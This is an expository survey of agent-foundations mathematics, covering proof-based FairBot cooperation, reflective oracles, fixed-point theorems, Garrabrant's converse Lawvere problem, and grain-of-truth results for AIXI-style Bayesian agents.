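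FairBot cooperates only after T has proved that its opponent cooperates, so it can't be exploited if T proves nothing false about what the players do. The players can use different programming languages and even different theories. Barasz and colleagues show that the argument still works if some common theory can carry it out and each player's own theory proves everything the common theory does.

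### Why the players don't wait forever

FairBot as defined needs an oracle, or a search that might never end. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) limits the search to proofs of at most k characters, which makes FairBot an ordinary program that always halts. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two of these bounded FairBots would do against each other for very large k, and all of them answered incorrectly at first.

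Two players that simulate each other get stuck, because each has to reproduce the other's whole run. Proof search doesn't require this, so the players' searches need not both run to the limit without success and lead both players to defect.

A proof about a program's run doesn't have to reproduce the run, just as the formula n(n + 1)/2 lets you find the sum of the numbers from 1 to n without adding them. The FairBots' proof uses only the fact that if a short enough proof exists, both searches will find it. There are more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters, so a record of a search through all of them could not fit into 1,000 characters, but a general argument about the search might.

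Even a player that simulates its opponent and copies its move can get FairBot to cooperate. If FairBot's proof search has a limit, the simulation ends when the search does, and T can prove that the simulator will do what FairBot does. A short enough proof that the simulator cooperates would therefore make both cooperate, and for a large enough limit, Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists.

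Critch's theorem covers any two players that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the opponent does, provided each searches further when the opponent's text is longer. The proof system also has to satisfy some technical conditions, and the search limits have to be large enough, though nobody has said how large. One of Levine's open problems is to verify a condition of the theorem for one specific proof system and calculate an explicit limit. He suggests starting with a table of the smallest limits at which simple pairs of players cooperate. He also reports that Duclaux and colleagues have checked proof-based cooperation in Lean, a language for computer-verifiable proofs, with software that writes the proofs for given pairs of programs.

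### Players that FairBot gets wrong

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 points where it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues fix this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

PrudentBot needs a stronger theory for its second proof. FairBot defects against the constant defector because PA doesn't prove that the defector cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove by Gödel's second theorem. So PrudentBot searches for its first proof in PA and its second in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. If it used only PA for both proofs, it couldn't cooperate even with itself.

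No player does best against every opponent, since for any player someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that player. Barasz and colleagues also caution that their results don't show that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice, because the players exchange source code with perfect reliability and their proof searches might take impossibly long.

The chicken rule also stops FairBot from cooperating when both players use the same theory T. If T proved that the chicken-rule player cooperates, it would prove that the player doesn't defect, and the player would then defect. A sound T therefore has no such proof, so FairBot defects. Two copies of the chicken-rule player can still cooperate, because each can prove "if I cooperate, so does my copy" without proving that either will. FairBot can't use that conditional, because it needs a proof that the other player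 will cooperate.

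## Do probabilistic predictions remove the contradiction?

Chooser can defeat any definite prediction of its choice by reading it and taking the other bill. But a prediction can also be a probability. Let action 1 be taking the ten-dollar bill and action 0 taking the five, and let the prediction be p, the probability that Chooser takes action 1. Chooser can flip coins to decide, so let r(p) be the probability that it takes action 1 after reading p. The prediction is correct when r(p) = p.

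Suppose Chooser responds with r(p) = 1 − p. A prediction of 0.9 is wrong, because Chooser then takes the ten with probability 0.1, but a prediction of 0.5 is correct. Doing the opposite was the only one of the four ways to respond to a definite prediction that had no fixed point, and with probabilistic predictions it has one at p = 0.5.

### Brouwer's theorem

A response is continuous if small enough changes in p make only small changes in r(p). Every continuous response has a fixed point, because r(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, and a continuous quantity can't change sign without being zero somewhere.

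This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a closed ball in finite-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point. The higher-dimensional cases matter when a prediction contains several numbers. With three bills, for example, the possible predictions form a triangle, since the three probabilities must add up to 1. The theorem covers the triangle because it can be continuously deformed into a disc and back.

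There may be several fixed points. If r(p) = p², for example, both 0 and 1 are correct predictions.

### A response that jumps

Now suppose Chooser takes action 1 exactly when p is below one half. If p is below one half, Chooser is certain to take the ten, so p should have been 1. If p is one half or more, Chooser is certain to take the five, so p should have been 0. So no prediction is correct. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply, because the response jumps from 1 to 0 at one half. Scriven's pollster, whose voters also reacted abruptly, had no correct forecast for the same reason.

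An agent can respond like this without being contrary. Suppose that action 1 pays 100(1 − p) dollars and action 0 pays 100p dollars, so the less expected action pays more. An agent that only wants money will take action 1 when p is below one half and action 0 when p is above it. At exactly one half, both actions pay 50 dollars, so the agent does equally well by choosing either one or flipping a coin.

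Let R(p) be the set of best responses to p. R(p) contains only 1 when p is below one half, only 0 when p is above one half, and every number from 0 to 1 when p is one half. So one half is a best response to itself.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends Brouwer's to such sets of responses. The possible predictions must form a closed, bounded and convex set, where "convex" means that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Some p then belongs to R(p), provided that:

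- every R(p) is convex and has at least one member;
- R has a closed graph, which means that if a series of predictions approaches p, and a permitted response to each of them approaches r, then r is a permitted response to p.

Convexity matters because an agent that could take either action at one half, but couldn't mix them, would have R(½) = {0, 1} and therefore no fixed point.

Kakutani's theorem doesn't help with the contrary Chooser, because its rule requires it to take the five when p is exactly 0.5. But Chooser can follow that rule only if it can distinguish 0.5 from numbers arbitrarily close to it. Suppose it reads p with a uniformly random error of up to 0.01 in either direction. Its probability of taking the five then falls continuously from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51, and it equals 0.5 at p = 0.5, so 0.5 is a correct prediction. We can therefore restore the fixed point by limiting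 how precisely the agent reads the prediction, without limiting how it responds to what it reads.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, put the imprecision into the predictor. Their agents are machines that can flip coins and consult an oracle O, which answers questions about these same machines. A query consists of a machine M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. It is reflective if two conditions hold for every machine M that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1:

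- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O is certain to answer 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O is certain to answer 0.

If the probability is exactly p, O may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any probability. Its answers are independent of each other, even when a machine repeats a query.

Fallenstein and colleagues note that an oracle for the halting problem can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, machines that consult the oracle.

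We can now build a machine L designed to contradict the oracle O. L obtains its own text by Kleene's theorem, queries O on whether L outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, and outputs the opposite of the answer. If O answers 1 with probability a, then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

- If 1 − a were greater than one half, O would be certain to answer 1. Then a would be 1 and 1 − a would be 0.
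- If 1 − a were less than one half, O would be certain to answer 0. Then a would be 0 and 1 − a would be 1.

Both cases are impossible, so a and 1 − a both equal one half. L outputs 1 half the time, and O answers L's query either way with equal probability. L makes no random choices itself, so all the randomness in its output comes from the oracle. The argument applies to every reflective oracle, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016).

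The oracle's coin can be biased. If L asks about a probability of 0.3 instead of one half, the same reasoning shows that L outputs 1 with probability 0.3, so O answers 1 with probability 0.7. Another machine could ask about one half twice and output 1 only if both answers are 0. If O answers 1 with probability a, this machine outputs 1 with probability (1 − a)², which again has to be one half, so a is about 0.29.

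### Why such an oracle exists

The calculation for L assumes that a reflective oracle exists. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one does by treating an oracle as a single, very large prediction and applying Kakutani's theorem.

A candidate prediction assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every query and every machine, including machines partway through a run. The number for a query is the probability that the oracle answers 1, and the number for a machine is meant to be the probability that the machine outputs 1. Each candidate contains infinitely many numbers, but the set of candidates is convex and also compact, which in finite dimensions means closed and bounded.

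The rules for updating a candidate are:

- The new answer to a query (M, p) is 1 if the old value of M is greater than p, and 0 if it is less. If they are equal, any probability is permitted.
- If M has halted, its new value is its output.
- If M's next step is an ordinary one, its new value is the old value of the machine in the state after that step.
- If M's next step is a coin flip or a query, its new value is the average of the old values for the two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

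For L, the updated value is 1 − a, where a is the old probability of answering 1 to L's query. The rules can leave both the value and the probability unchanged only when each is one half.

The permitted updates of any candidate form a non-empty convex set, and the map from candidates to their permitted updates has a closed graph. For example, if the values of M approach a number greater than p, they are eventually all greater than p, so the updated answers are eventually all 1. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem then gives a candidate that is one of its own permitted updates. By following each machine step by step, Fallenstein and colleagues show that if a machine halts with probability 1, this candidate gives the machine's true probability of outputting 1. The candidate's answers therefore form a reflective oracle.

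If the update rule fixed the answer at the threshold, say by always answering 0 when the value equals p, the graph would no longer be closed and the proof would fail. No proof could work in that case, because L has no consistent output unless the oracle can answer at random.

### Choosing with a reflective oracle

A machine can also use the oracle to choose between actions. Chooser's payoffs are scaled from 0 to 1, with ten dollars worth 1 and five dollars worth 0.5. Let u₁ and u₀ be the expected payoffs of actions 1 and 0, and let E be a machine that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. This probability is greater than one half exactly when action 1 is better. Chooser asks O whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, and takes the action whose number O returns. If action 1 is taking the ten and action 0 is taking the five, the probability is (1 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75,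 so O certainly returns 1 and Chooser takes the ten.

Chooser gets the two-bill problem right because its designer supplied a program that computes what would happen if Chooser's output were replaced by 0 or by 1. An agent that searches for proofs has to work out these outcomes from the text of the world, which is where the five-and-ten problem arose. A reflective oracle lets an agent predict a world that contains agents like itself, but someone still has to specify what "if it took the five" means.

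The oracle is more useful when there are other players. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic programs that could predict each other perfectly, whichever player was about to lose would switch, so no pair of choices would be consistent. With a reflective oracle, each player can use its own version of E, which runs the other player's program to find the expected payoffs. Each then chooses heads half the time.

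This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such players play a Nash equilibrium in every game. In ordinary game theory, the description of a game lists its players. Here the players are just programs in the environment, and the random choices in their strategies come from the oracle's answers.

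### Can one space of agents contain every policy?

Reflective oracles give up ordinary computability. Garrabrant (2017) asks in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* whether continuity alone could allow agents to respond to each other in every reasonable way.

Garrabrant considers a space X of possible agents, where some agents are close to each other and others are far apart. An agent observes one other agent and then takes action 1 with some probability, so its policy is a function from X to the interval [0, 1]. Policies should be continuous, meaning that small changes in the observed agent make only small changes in this probability. Small changes in an agent should also make only small changes in its policy, and every continuous policy should belong to some agent. Garrabrant asks whether there is a space X with a continuous map from X onto the set of all continuous functions from X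 to [0, 1].

We can picture the map as a table with a row and a column for every agent, in which every continuous policy appears as a row. The usual diagonal argument doesn't rule out such a table. By Lawvere's theorem, that argument would need a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself with no fixed point, and Brouwer's theorem shows that none exists.

The diagonal argument does rule out the same table with points on a circle in place of probabilities, because a quarter turn of the circle is continuous and has no fixed point. Garrabrant uses this to test proposed solutions. If a construction would work equally well for the circle, it must contain a mistake.

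He originally also asked that each policy belong to exactly one agent and that small changes in the policy make only small changes in the agent. Sam Eisenstat showed that this is impossible. If it were possible, Lawvere's proof would give a continuous way to choose a fixed point for every continuous response, but no such way exists. For example, suppose a response adds a small number t to p, stopping at 0 or 1. If t is 0.001, the only fixed point is 1, and if t is −0.001, the only fixed point is 0, so a tiny change in the response moves the fixed point from one end of the interval to the other.

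If the space X existed, Lawvere's theorem would imply the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's. This would connect the family of results that includes quines and Gödel's theorems with the one that includes Nash equilibria and reflective oracles.

A commenter on the post objects that continuity is a strange requirement for agents. A perfect player of Matching Pennies has to switch abruptly between heads and tails when the opponent's probability of choosing heads passes one half, and no agent in X can do that.

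### An agent that returns the same treatment

In *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, Garrabrant (2017) asks for a stronger property and motivates it with the prisoner's dilemma. Unlike the proof-based FairBot, his FairBot cooperates with exactly the same probability as its opponent.

If every continuous policy belongs to some agent, then for any agent A there is an agent A′ that treats everyone as they treat A. FairBot treats everyone as they treat FairBot, so to get it we need an A for which A′ is A itself. Having an agent for every continuous policy doesn't guarantee this. Garrabrant therefore asks that, for every continuous rule assigning a policy to each agent, at least one agent already have the policy the rule assigns to it. This is the continuous counterpart of Rogers's version of the recursion theorem.

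He also considers UnfairBot, which cooperates with probability 1 minus its opponent's probability of cooperating. If agents could only cooperate or defect with certainty, pairing UnfairBot with FairBot would be contradictory, because FairBot would have to match UnfairBot while UnfairBot did the opposite of FairBot. With probabilities, each cooperates with probability 1/2.

### Eisenstat's answer with oracles

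Eisenstat solved a version of both problems in which computability replaces continuity. The agents are numbered machines with access to a reflective oracle O. A policy is O-computable if some such machine halts on every input with probability 1, always outputs 0 or 1, and outputs 1 with exactly the probability the policy requires. Eisenstat's theorem gives an O-computable table f in which every O-computable policy is a row.

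No such table exists for ordinary programs, because a program can't fill the gaps left by programs that run forever, but a machine with a reflective oracle can.

This requires a slightly stronger kind of oracle, which Fallenstein and colleagues also prove to exist. It answers 1 for certain if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 for certain if M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 when p is below 0.3 and 0 when p is above 0.5, but can give either answer when p is between them. In effect, it can divide the 0.2 probability that M runs forever between the two outputs in any proportion.

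Eisenstat's totalising lemma turns any machine M into a machine that halts with probability 1 and outputs each of 0 and 1 at least as often as M does. The new machine works as follows:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Ask O whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than the midpoint of the interval.
3. Flip a fair coin. On heads, output O's answer and stop.
4. On tails, keep the upper half of the interval if O answered 1 and the lower half if it answered 0, and go back to step 2.

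The new machine stops after two rounds on average. If M always halts, the new machine outputs 0 and 1 with exactly the same probabilities as M. For example, suppose M outputs 1 with probability 5/8. O answers 1 at the midpoint 1/2 and 0 at 3/4. The third midpoint is 5/8, so O may answer either way. If it answers 1, all its later answers are 0, and if it answers 0, all its later answers are 1. The new machine stops in the first round with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. Its probability of outputting 1 is therefore 1/2 + 1/8 if the third answer is 1 and 1/2 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … if the third answer is 0, and both sums equal 5/8.

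Let f(i, n) be the probability that the totalised version of machine i outputs 1 on input n. This is the table in Eisenstat's theorem, because totalising a machine that already halts with probability 1 doesn't change what it does.

The diagonal argument no longer gives a contradiction. The policy g(n) = 1 − f(n, n) is O-computable, since a machine can run the totalised machine and reverse its output. So g is row i for some i. Then f(i, i) = 1 − f(i, i), so f(i, i) = 1/2.

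The policy that outputs 1 exactly when f(n, n) is below one half is not O-computable. If it were, it would be a row, and its own diagonal entry would have no possible value. A machine that tries to carry out this policy has to query O to compare f(n, n) with one half, and O may return a random answer when they are equal.

Eisenstat uses the recursion theorem to answer the stronger question. Take any O-computable rule that assigns a policy to each index i, and let s(i) be the index of a machine that carries out this policy. By Rogers's version of the theorem, which also holds for machines with an oracle, there is an i for which machines i and s(i) behave the same way. Machine s(i) halts with probability 1, so machine i does too, and totalising it doesn't change its behaviour. Row i of the table is therefore the policy the rule assigns to i. If that policy is "treat each machine as that machine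 treats machine i", machine i is FairBot.

These theorems also imply Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but Eisenstat notes that proving it this way would be circular, since the proof that reflective oracles exist uses Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's.

### Is the topological question still open?

Garrabrant thinks reflective oracles may provide everything he wanted from the space X except simplicity. His original question is still mathematically interesting, and several kinds of space can't serve as X.

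In the discussion of *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, David Simmons proved that X can't be a locally compact Polish space, a class that includes all finite-dimensional Euclidean spaces, such as lines and planes. He also considered uniformly continuous functions, for which the input precision needed to achieve a given output precision is the same everywhere. If the policies and the table must both be uniformly continuous, no metric space works. The proof constructs a policy that needs more precise inputs than the table can use.

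Simmons gives an example of the description length such precision requires. Suppose each agent has a description in bits, and its policy depends only on the first n bits of the other agent's description. There are 2ⁿ possible observations, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ policies that assign action 0 or 1 to each observation. An agent's description needs at least 2ⁿ bits to be able to specify any of these policies. If n is 10, that is 1,024 bits, although other agents observe only the first ten.

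The mathematician Rupert McCallum claimed to have found a space that answers Garrabrant's question. After Alex Mennen pointed out a problem, McCallum replaced the claim with one about two notions of closeness on the same set of agents. The finer notion applies when an agent acts, and the coarser one when others observe it.

McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, then claims to prove that no space answers the original question. The argument relies on Lawvere's proof being constructive, meaning that it shows how to find the fixed point, while Brouwer's theorem has no fully constructive proof in general. McCallum therefore looks for a continuous map from [0, 1] to itself with no fixed point in a restricted collection of numbers, even though the collection contains everything computable from its members, including a description of the map.

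This step doesn't seem to work in one dimension. If some fraction is a fixed point of the map, it is in the collection. If no fraction is, a program can find a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval. At each midpoint p, r(p) differs from p, so a precise enough calculation shows which is larger, and so which half contains a fixed point. The fixed point is then computable from the map's description, so it is in the collection too. This method doesn't extend to a square or a disc, where Brouwer's theorem needs more than computable constructions, but Garrabrant's question is about the interval.

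Mennen later showed, in the discussion of *Scott Garrabrant’s problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, that one of McCallum's claims about policies computable in a reasonable time was vacuous. This separate objection doesn't affect the impossibility claim, but the proof of that claim still has the problem with the interval. Unless someone repairs the proof, the original question remains open.

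### What the oracle costs

No program can compute a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could estimate, to within one third, the probability that O answers 1 to any query. We could then build a machine T that runs this program on the query "Does T output 1 with probability greater than one half?" T outputs 0 if the estimate is above one half and 1 otherwise. T flips no coins and never queries O, so its output is always the same. If that output is 1, O must answer 1 with certainty, so the estimate is at least two thirds and T outputs 0. If the output is 0, O must answer 0 with certainty, so the estimate is at most one third and T outputs 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no such program exists. The machine L avoided this contradiction because it could only query O for an answer, not calculate the probability of that answer.

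A program can compute suitable answers for some finite sets of queries. The machines involved must consult the oracle only about queries in the set, and only a limited number of times. Fallenstein and colleagues turn such a set into a game whose Nash equilibria give the answers. For L, the game has three players. The main player chooses the oracle's answer and receives a payoff of one half for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it receives 1 if a second player, the copy, chose 0, and nothing otherwise. A third player plays a variant of Matching Pennies against the copy, which forces the copy to choose 1 with the same probability as the main player. The main player is then willing to randomize between 0 and 1 only if that probability is one half.

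A reflective oracle also can't settle exact comparisons. If a machine flips a fair coin and outputs the result, O may always answer that the probability of a 1 is greater than one half, or always that it isn't. An answer of 1 therefore shows only that the probability is at least p. A machine can narrow the probability down to any precision by querying O with other fractions, but it can't establish that the probability is exactly one half. O may treat a machine that runs forever as though it always outputs 1. Leike and colleagues prove that no machine can solve the halting problem with the help of an arbitrary reflective oracle.

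A correct probability may still be a weak prediction. L can use O to compute that it has an even chance of outputting 1, but not to determine its output on a particular run. If an ordinary program halts, its output is fixed, so O can predict it with certainty. This includes programs such as Defier, which contradicts a particular computable predictor.

The conditions on O also allow many different oracles. Suppose a machine queries O about whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, and then outputs O's answer. O can always answer 1, always answer 0, or give each answer half the time, and all three satisfy the conditions. FairBot playing against itself allows even more possibilities. This FairBot cooperates with the same probability as its opponent, so any probability is consistent when the opponent is a copy. Some reflective oracle therefore makes both copies always cooperate,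 and another makes them always defect. Two proof-based FairBots, by contrast, always cooperate.

The same happens in any game with several Nash equilibria. Suppose two players each win a dollar if they both choose heads or both choose tails. The equilibria are both choosing heads, both choosing tails, and each flipping a fair coin. Fallenstein and colleagues show that each equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know. Without a shared oracle, the players would need some other way to agree. If one relied on an oracle for "both heads" and the other on an oracle for "both tails", their choices would never match and they would never win.

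## Can a universal Bayesian agent belong to its own hypothesis class?

Players with a reflective oracle can predict each other if they know which programs they are facing. An agent that doesn't know what kind of world it is in has to learn this by observation. A Bayesian agent starts with a hypothesis class, the set of possible environments to which it gives non-zero prior probability. If the world may contain other agents like this one, the class needs to include environments with such agents.

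### Learning by mixing hypotheses

Suppose a predictor sees a sequence of bits one at a time. It starts with probability 1/2 for "every bit is 1", 1/4 for "the bits alternate, starting with 0" and 1/4 for "each bit is a fair coin flip". If the first two bits are 0 and 1, the first hypothesis is refuted. These bits had probability 1 under the second hypothesis and 1/4 under the third, so the probabilities of those hypotheses are now 0.8 and 0.2. The predictor averages their forecasts using these weights and predicts that the next bit is 0 with probability 0.9.

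This average is a Bayesian mixture. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives two guarantees for mixtures over any list of hypotheses with positive weights, even an infinite one. If one of the hypotheses generates the data, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The second guarantee doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. Suppose a predictor receives a penalty of log₂(1/p) each time it gives probability p to the bit that occurs. Then on every sequence, the mixture's total penalty exceeds that of a hypothesis with weight w by at most log₂(1/w). For the alternating hypothesis, which has weight 1/4, the excess is at most two bits, however long the sequence.

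In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a weighted mixture of all computable hypotheses. In the usual version, a hypothesis whose shortest program has n bits gets a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this class in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), arguing that it includes essentially any conceivable natural environment.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an agent built on such a mixture. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less. Its hypotheses are programs that receive AIXI's actions as input and return observations and rewards, so none of them predicts what AIXI will do.

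### Putnam's contrary sequence

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that a predictor can't be both computable and able to learn every computable sequence. As an example, take a rule due to Laplace. After n bits, of which k were ones, it gives probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to a 1. We build a sequence by always taking the bit that the rule thinks less likely, or 0 if there is a tie:

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit |
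|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

The result is the very simple sequence 010101…, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half.

The mixture of three hypotheses learns this sequence easily. Its own contrary sequence starts with 0, because the mixture gives a 1 probability 5/8. After that 0 it gives a 1 probability 5/6, so the next bit is 0 again. The second 0 refutes the alternating hypothesis and leaves only the coin hypothesis, so every further prediction is a tie and the sequence is 0000…. Laplace's rule learns this sequence, so each predictor learns the sequence that defeats the other.

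The construction works for any computable predictor. A program can run the predictor on the bits so far and print the less likely bit, so the contrary sequence is computable. The counterpredictive program Defier needed its own source code because its predictor took that code as input. Here the predictor takes only the bits so far as input, so the contrary program needs the predictor's code but not its own.

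It follows that the mixture over all computable hypotheses isn't computable, since it would learn all these sequences.

The argument allows a predictor to belong to its own class. We can add the mixture of three to its own list as a fourth hypothesis with weight 1/10 and multiply the other weights by 9/10. The new mixture is nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the old one, so every prediction stays the same. This works for any mixture whose weights sum to 1. The enlarged class still lacks 0000…, but it contains its own predictor.

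### Levin's repair

Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's proposal rigorous around 1970 by admitting hypotheses that may stop making predictions. Each hypothesis is a program that reads random bits and prints bits, but may at some point stop printing and run forever. A program can list all such hypotheses, although no program can list exactly those that never stop printing. Allowing partial functions makes a universal machine possible in the same way. The mixture over Levin's class belongs to the class, and a program can approximate the probability it gives to any finite sequence from below, with estimates that never decrease.

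But a prediction is the probability of the sequence with the next bit added, divided by its probability without it. As the estimates of both probabilities rise, their ratio can rise or fall. The predictions are therefore only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of estimates that converges to the right value, but need not show how close the latest estimate is. For example, a program can run another program, output "it runs forever" at first, and switch to "it halts" if the other program halts. Its final output is always right, but there is no general way to tell whether the current output is final.

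Sterkenburg uses another contrary sequence to show that the predictions can't be approximated from below. If they could, a program could print 1s until it confirmed that the predictor gave another 1 a probability above one half, then print a 0 and start again. The predictor would be wrong infinitely often on a computable sequence, although it is supposed to learn every such sequence.

He also asks what it would be like to use a limit-computable predictor. At some point we have to stop refining a guess and act on it. If a program determines when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Neth likewise concludes that no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the predictor it approximates.

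### Why quining doesn't help AIXI

Kleene's theorem gives a program access to its own code, but it doesn't apply to AIXI because no program computes AIXI. According to Leike and colleagues, the best policies for the kind of environments Levin's class allows aren't even limit-computable in general.

A program that can consult a strong enough oracle, A, could compute AIXI's choices. The recursion theorem holds for such programs too, because its proof only edits program text, and an instruction to consult A is just more text. AIXI, implemented this way, could print its own source code on request. But its hypotheses would still be programs that can't consult A, and none of them would correctly predict what another AIXI does in every situation.

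Letting the hypotheses consult the oracle A as well doesn't solve the problem. The contrary sequence for any predictor that uses A is also computable with A, so a mixture that learns everything computable with A needs a stronger oracle. Sterkenburg notes that the same thing happens at every level of the standard hierarchy of oracles that begins with the halting problem. The agent always has to be more powerful than its hypotheses. AIXI has unlimited memory and time, so the problem doesn't come from the agent being smaller than its world.

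### A grain of truth

We could add a pure predictor's mixture to its own class without changing the mixture. An agent is harder to add because it chooses the best action instead of averaging. If we add the agent to the class, its beliefs about the other agents change, so its best policy may change, and the new policy may be missing from the class.

Kalai and Lehrer studied this problem in 1993 for infinitely repeated games. A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies that the other players actually use. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best strategies for players whose priors are over that class.

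It is easy to find small hypothesis classes that contain their own Bayesian agents. One example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is the class of strategies that cooperate until a set round, which may be "never", or until someone defects, and then defect forever. If a player is sure that the opponent uses one of these strategies, the player's best response is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever. That strategy is also in the class. The class no longer has this property if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Against tit for tat, it can be better to cooperate again after a defection, and no strategy in the original class does that.

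Leike and colleagues found the first large solution. Their class contains every environment that a coin-flipping machine with access to a fixed reflective oracle O can compute, with O filling the gaps left by machines that might run forever. They assume that:

- there are finitely many actions and finitely many possible observations and rewards;
- rewards lie between 0 and 1;
- the weights on future rewards are computable, have a finite total, and leave a computable remainder after any number of steps;
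- a program can approximate the prior probabilities from below.

The mixture over this class is computable with O, so it belongs to the class. The best policy is also computable with O. To compare two actions, a machine estimates the value of each by looking further and further ahead, with a known bound on how much the remaining future could add. It then queries O to choose an action, as Chooser did in the two-bill problem. Since the agents' beliefs and choices are computable with O, a computable world that contains several of them is computable with O even when the agents are included, and each agent assigns that world positive probability.

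Putnam's construction doesn't work against this class. A contrary machine can query O on whether the mixture gives a 1 a probability above one half, then print the opposite bit. Because this machine is in the class, the convergence guarantee means the mixture must eventually predict it correctly. As with the machine L, which also output the opposite of the oracle's answer, the only correct prediction is one half. So the mixture eventually gives exactly one half, and the contrary machine's output becomes a series of nearly fair coin flips.

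### Having the right hypothesis and still acting badly

Leike and colleagues cite a theorem that if a Bayesian agent's hypothesis class contains the true environment, the agent's estimate of how well its own policy will do converges to the truth with probability 1. The theorem doesn't cover policies that the agent never tries.

They illustrate the difference with repeated rounds of Matching Pennies between two agents that don't know they are playing it. The first agent, which wins when the choices match, repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest. Either could win every round by changing its policy, but each has a prior that makes it nearly certain that any deviation would bring zero reward forever. Both give the true environment positive probability and predict their own rewards ever more accurately,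 but neither deviates, so neither finds out that its belief about deviating is wrong.

Agents that use Thompson sampling do better. Such an agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again, so it tries actions that a Bayesian would avoid. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this, for each agent the probability that its policy is within any fixed margin of the best response approaches 1. The agents still don't learn what would happen after events that never occur.

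Wyeth, Leike and colleagues later found that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns Bayesian players rather than Thompson sampling. They supplied the missing proof, which assumes that the players know the payoffs, see all of each other's moves and start with independent beliefs about each other's strategies. Under these assumptions, the players' behaviour comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium with probability 1. In Matching Pennies, if the players care very little about later rounds, each ends up choosing heads about half the time.

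The players need a mixture of strategies that is itself a strategy in the class, but the prior weights may sum to less than 1. To fill the gap consistently, the machine that computes the mixture needs the probabilities it assigned to the moves so far. The proof uses Kleene's recursion theorem to give the machine its own code, so it can query the oracle about itself without running itself.

Earlier impossibility theorems seemed to exclude such a result. John Nachbar showed that in many repeated games, no class of strategies can meet four conditions at once. One condition is, roughly, that for every randomized strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only makes choices the randomized one could plausibly have made. Wyeth and colleagues show that their class doesn't meet this condition. One strategy in the class queries the oracle in round t about what machine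 number t would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class has a machine number, so in the round with that number it makes a choice that the oracle-querying strategy never makes.

### How close a program can get

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Leike and colleagues describe a program that finds one by trial and error. It fills in a table of approximate answers to the first k questions and checks them by running the relevant machines for k steps. If the answers are consistent, it adds another question and doubles the precision. If it gets stuck, it goes back and changes earlier answers. It revises each part of the table only finitely many times, so the table converges to a reflective oracle.

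With this oracle, the agents' policies are limit-computable too. Given the halting problem as an oracle, a program could calculate the mixture's predictions to any precision and build a sequence that contradicts them. That sequence is limit-computable, but it can't be in the class because the mixture never learns to predict it. The class therefore contains every computable environment and some others, but not every limit-computable one, so the agent can belong to its own class consistently with Putnam's argument.

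Limit computability is little help to an agent that has to act by a deadline. A program that runs the search for an hour produces a table that may still be wrong, and the table doesn't show how wrong it is.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI plans by assuming that it will act optimally at every later step. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which instead predicts its later actions. It uses one mixture over environments and another over its own possible policies, and chooses the action with the best expected result, given how it predicts it will act afterwards. Similarly, a chess player might avoid a strong opening that they expect to mishandle later.

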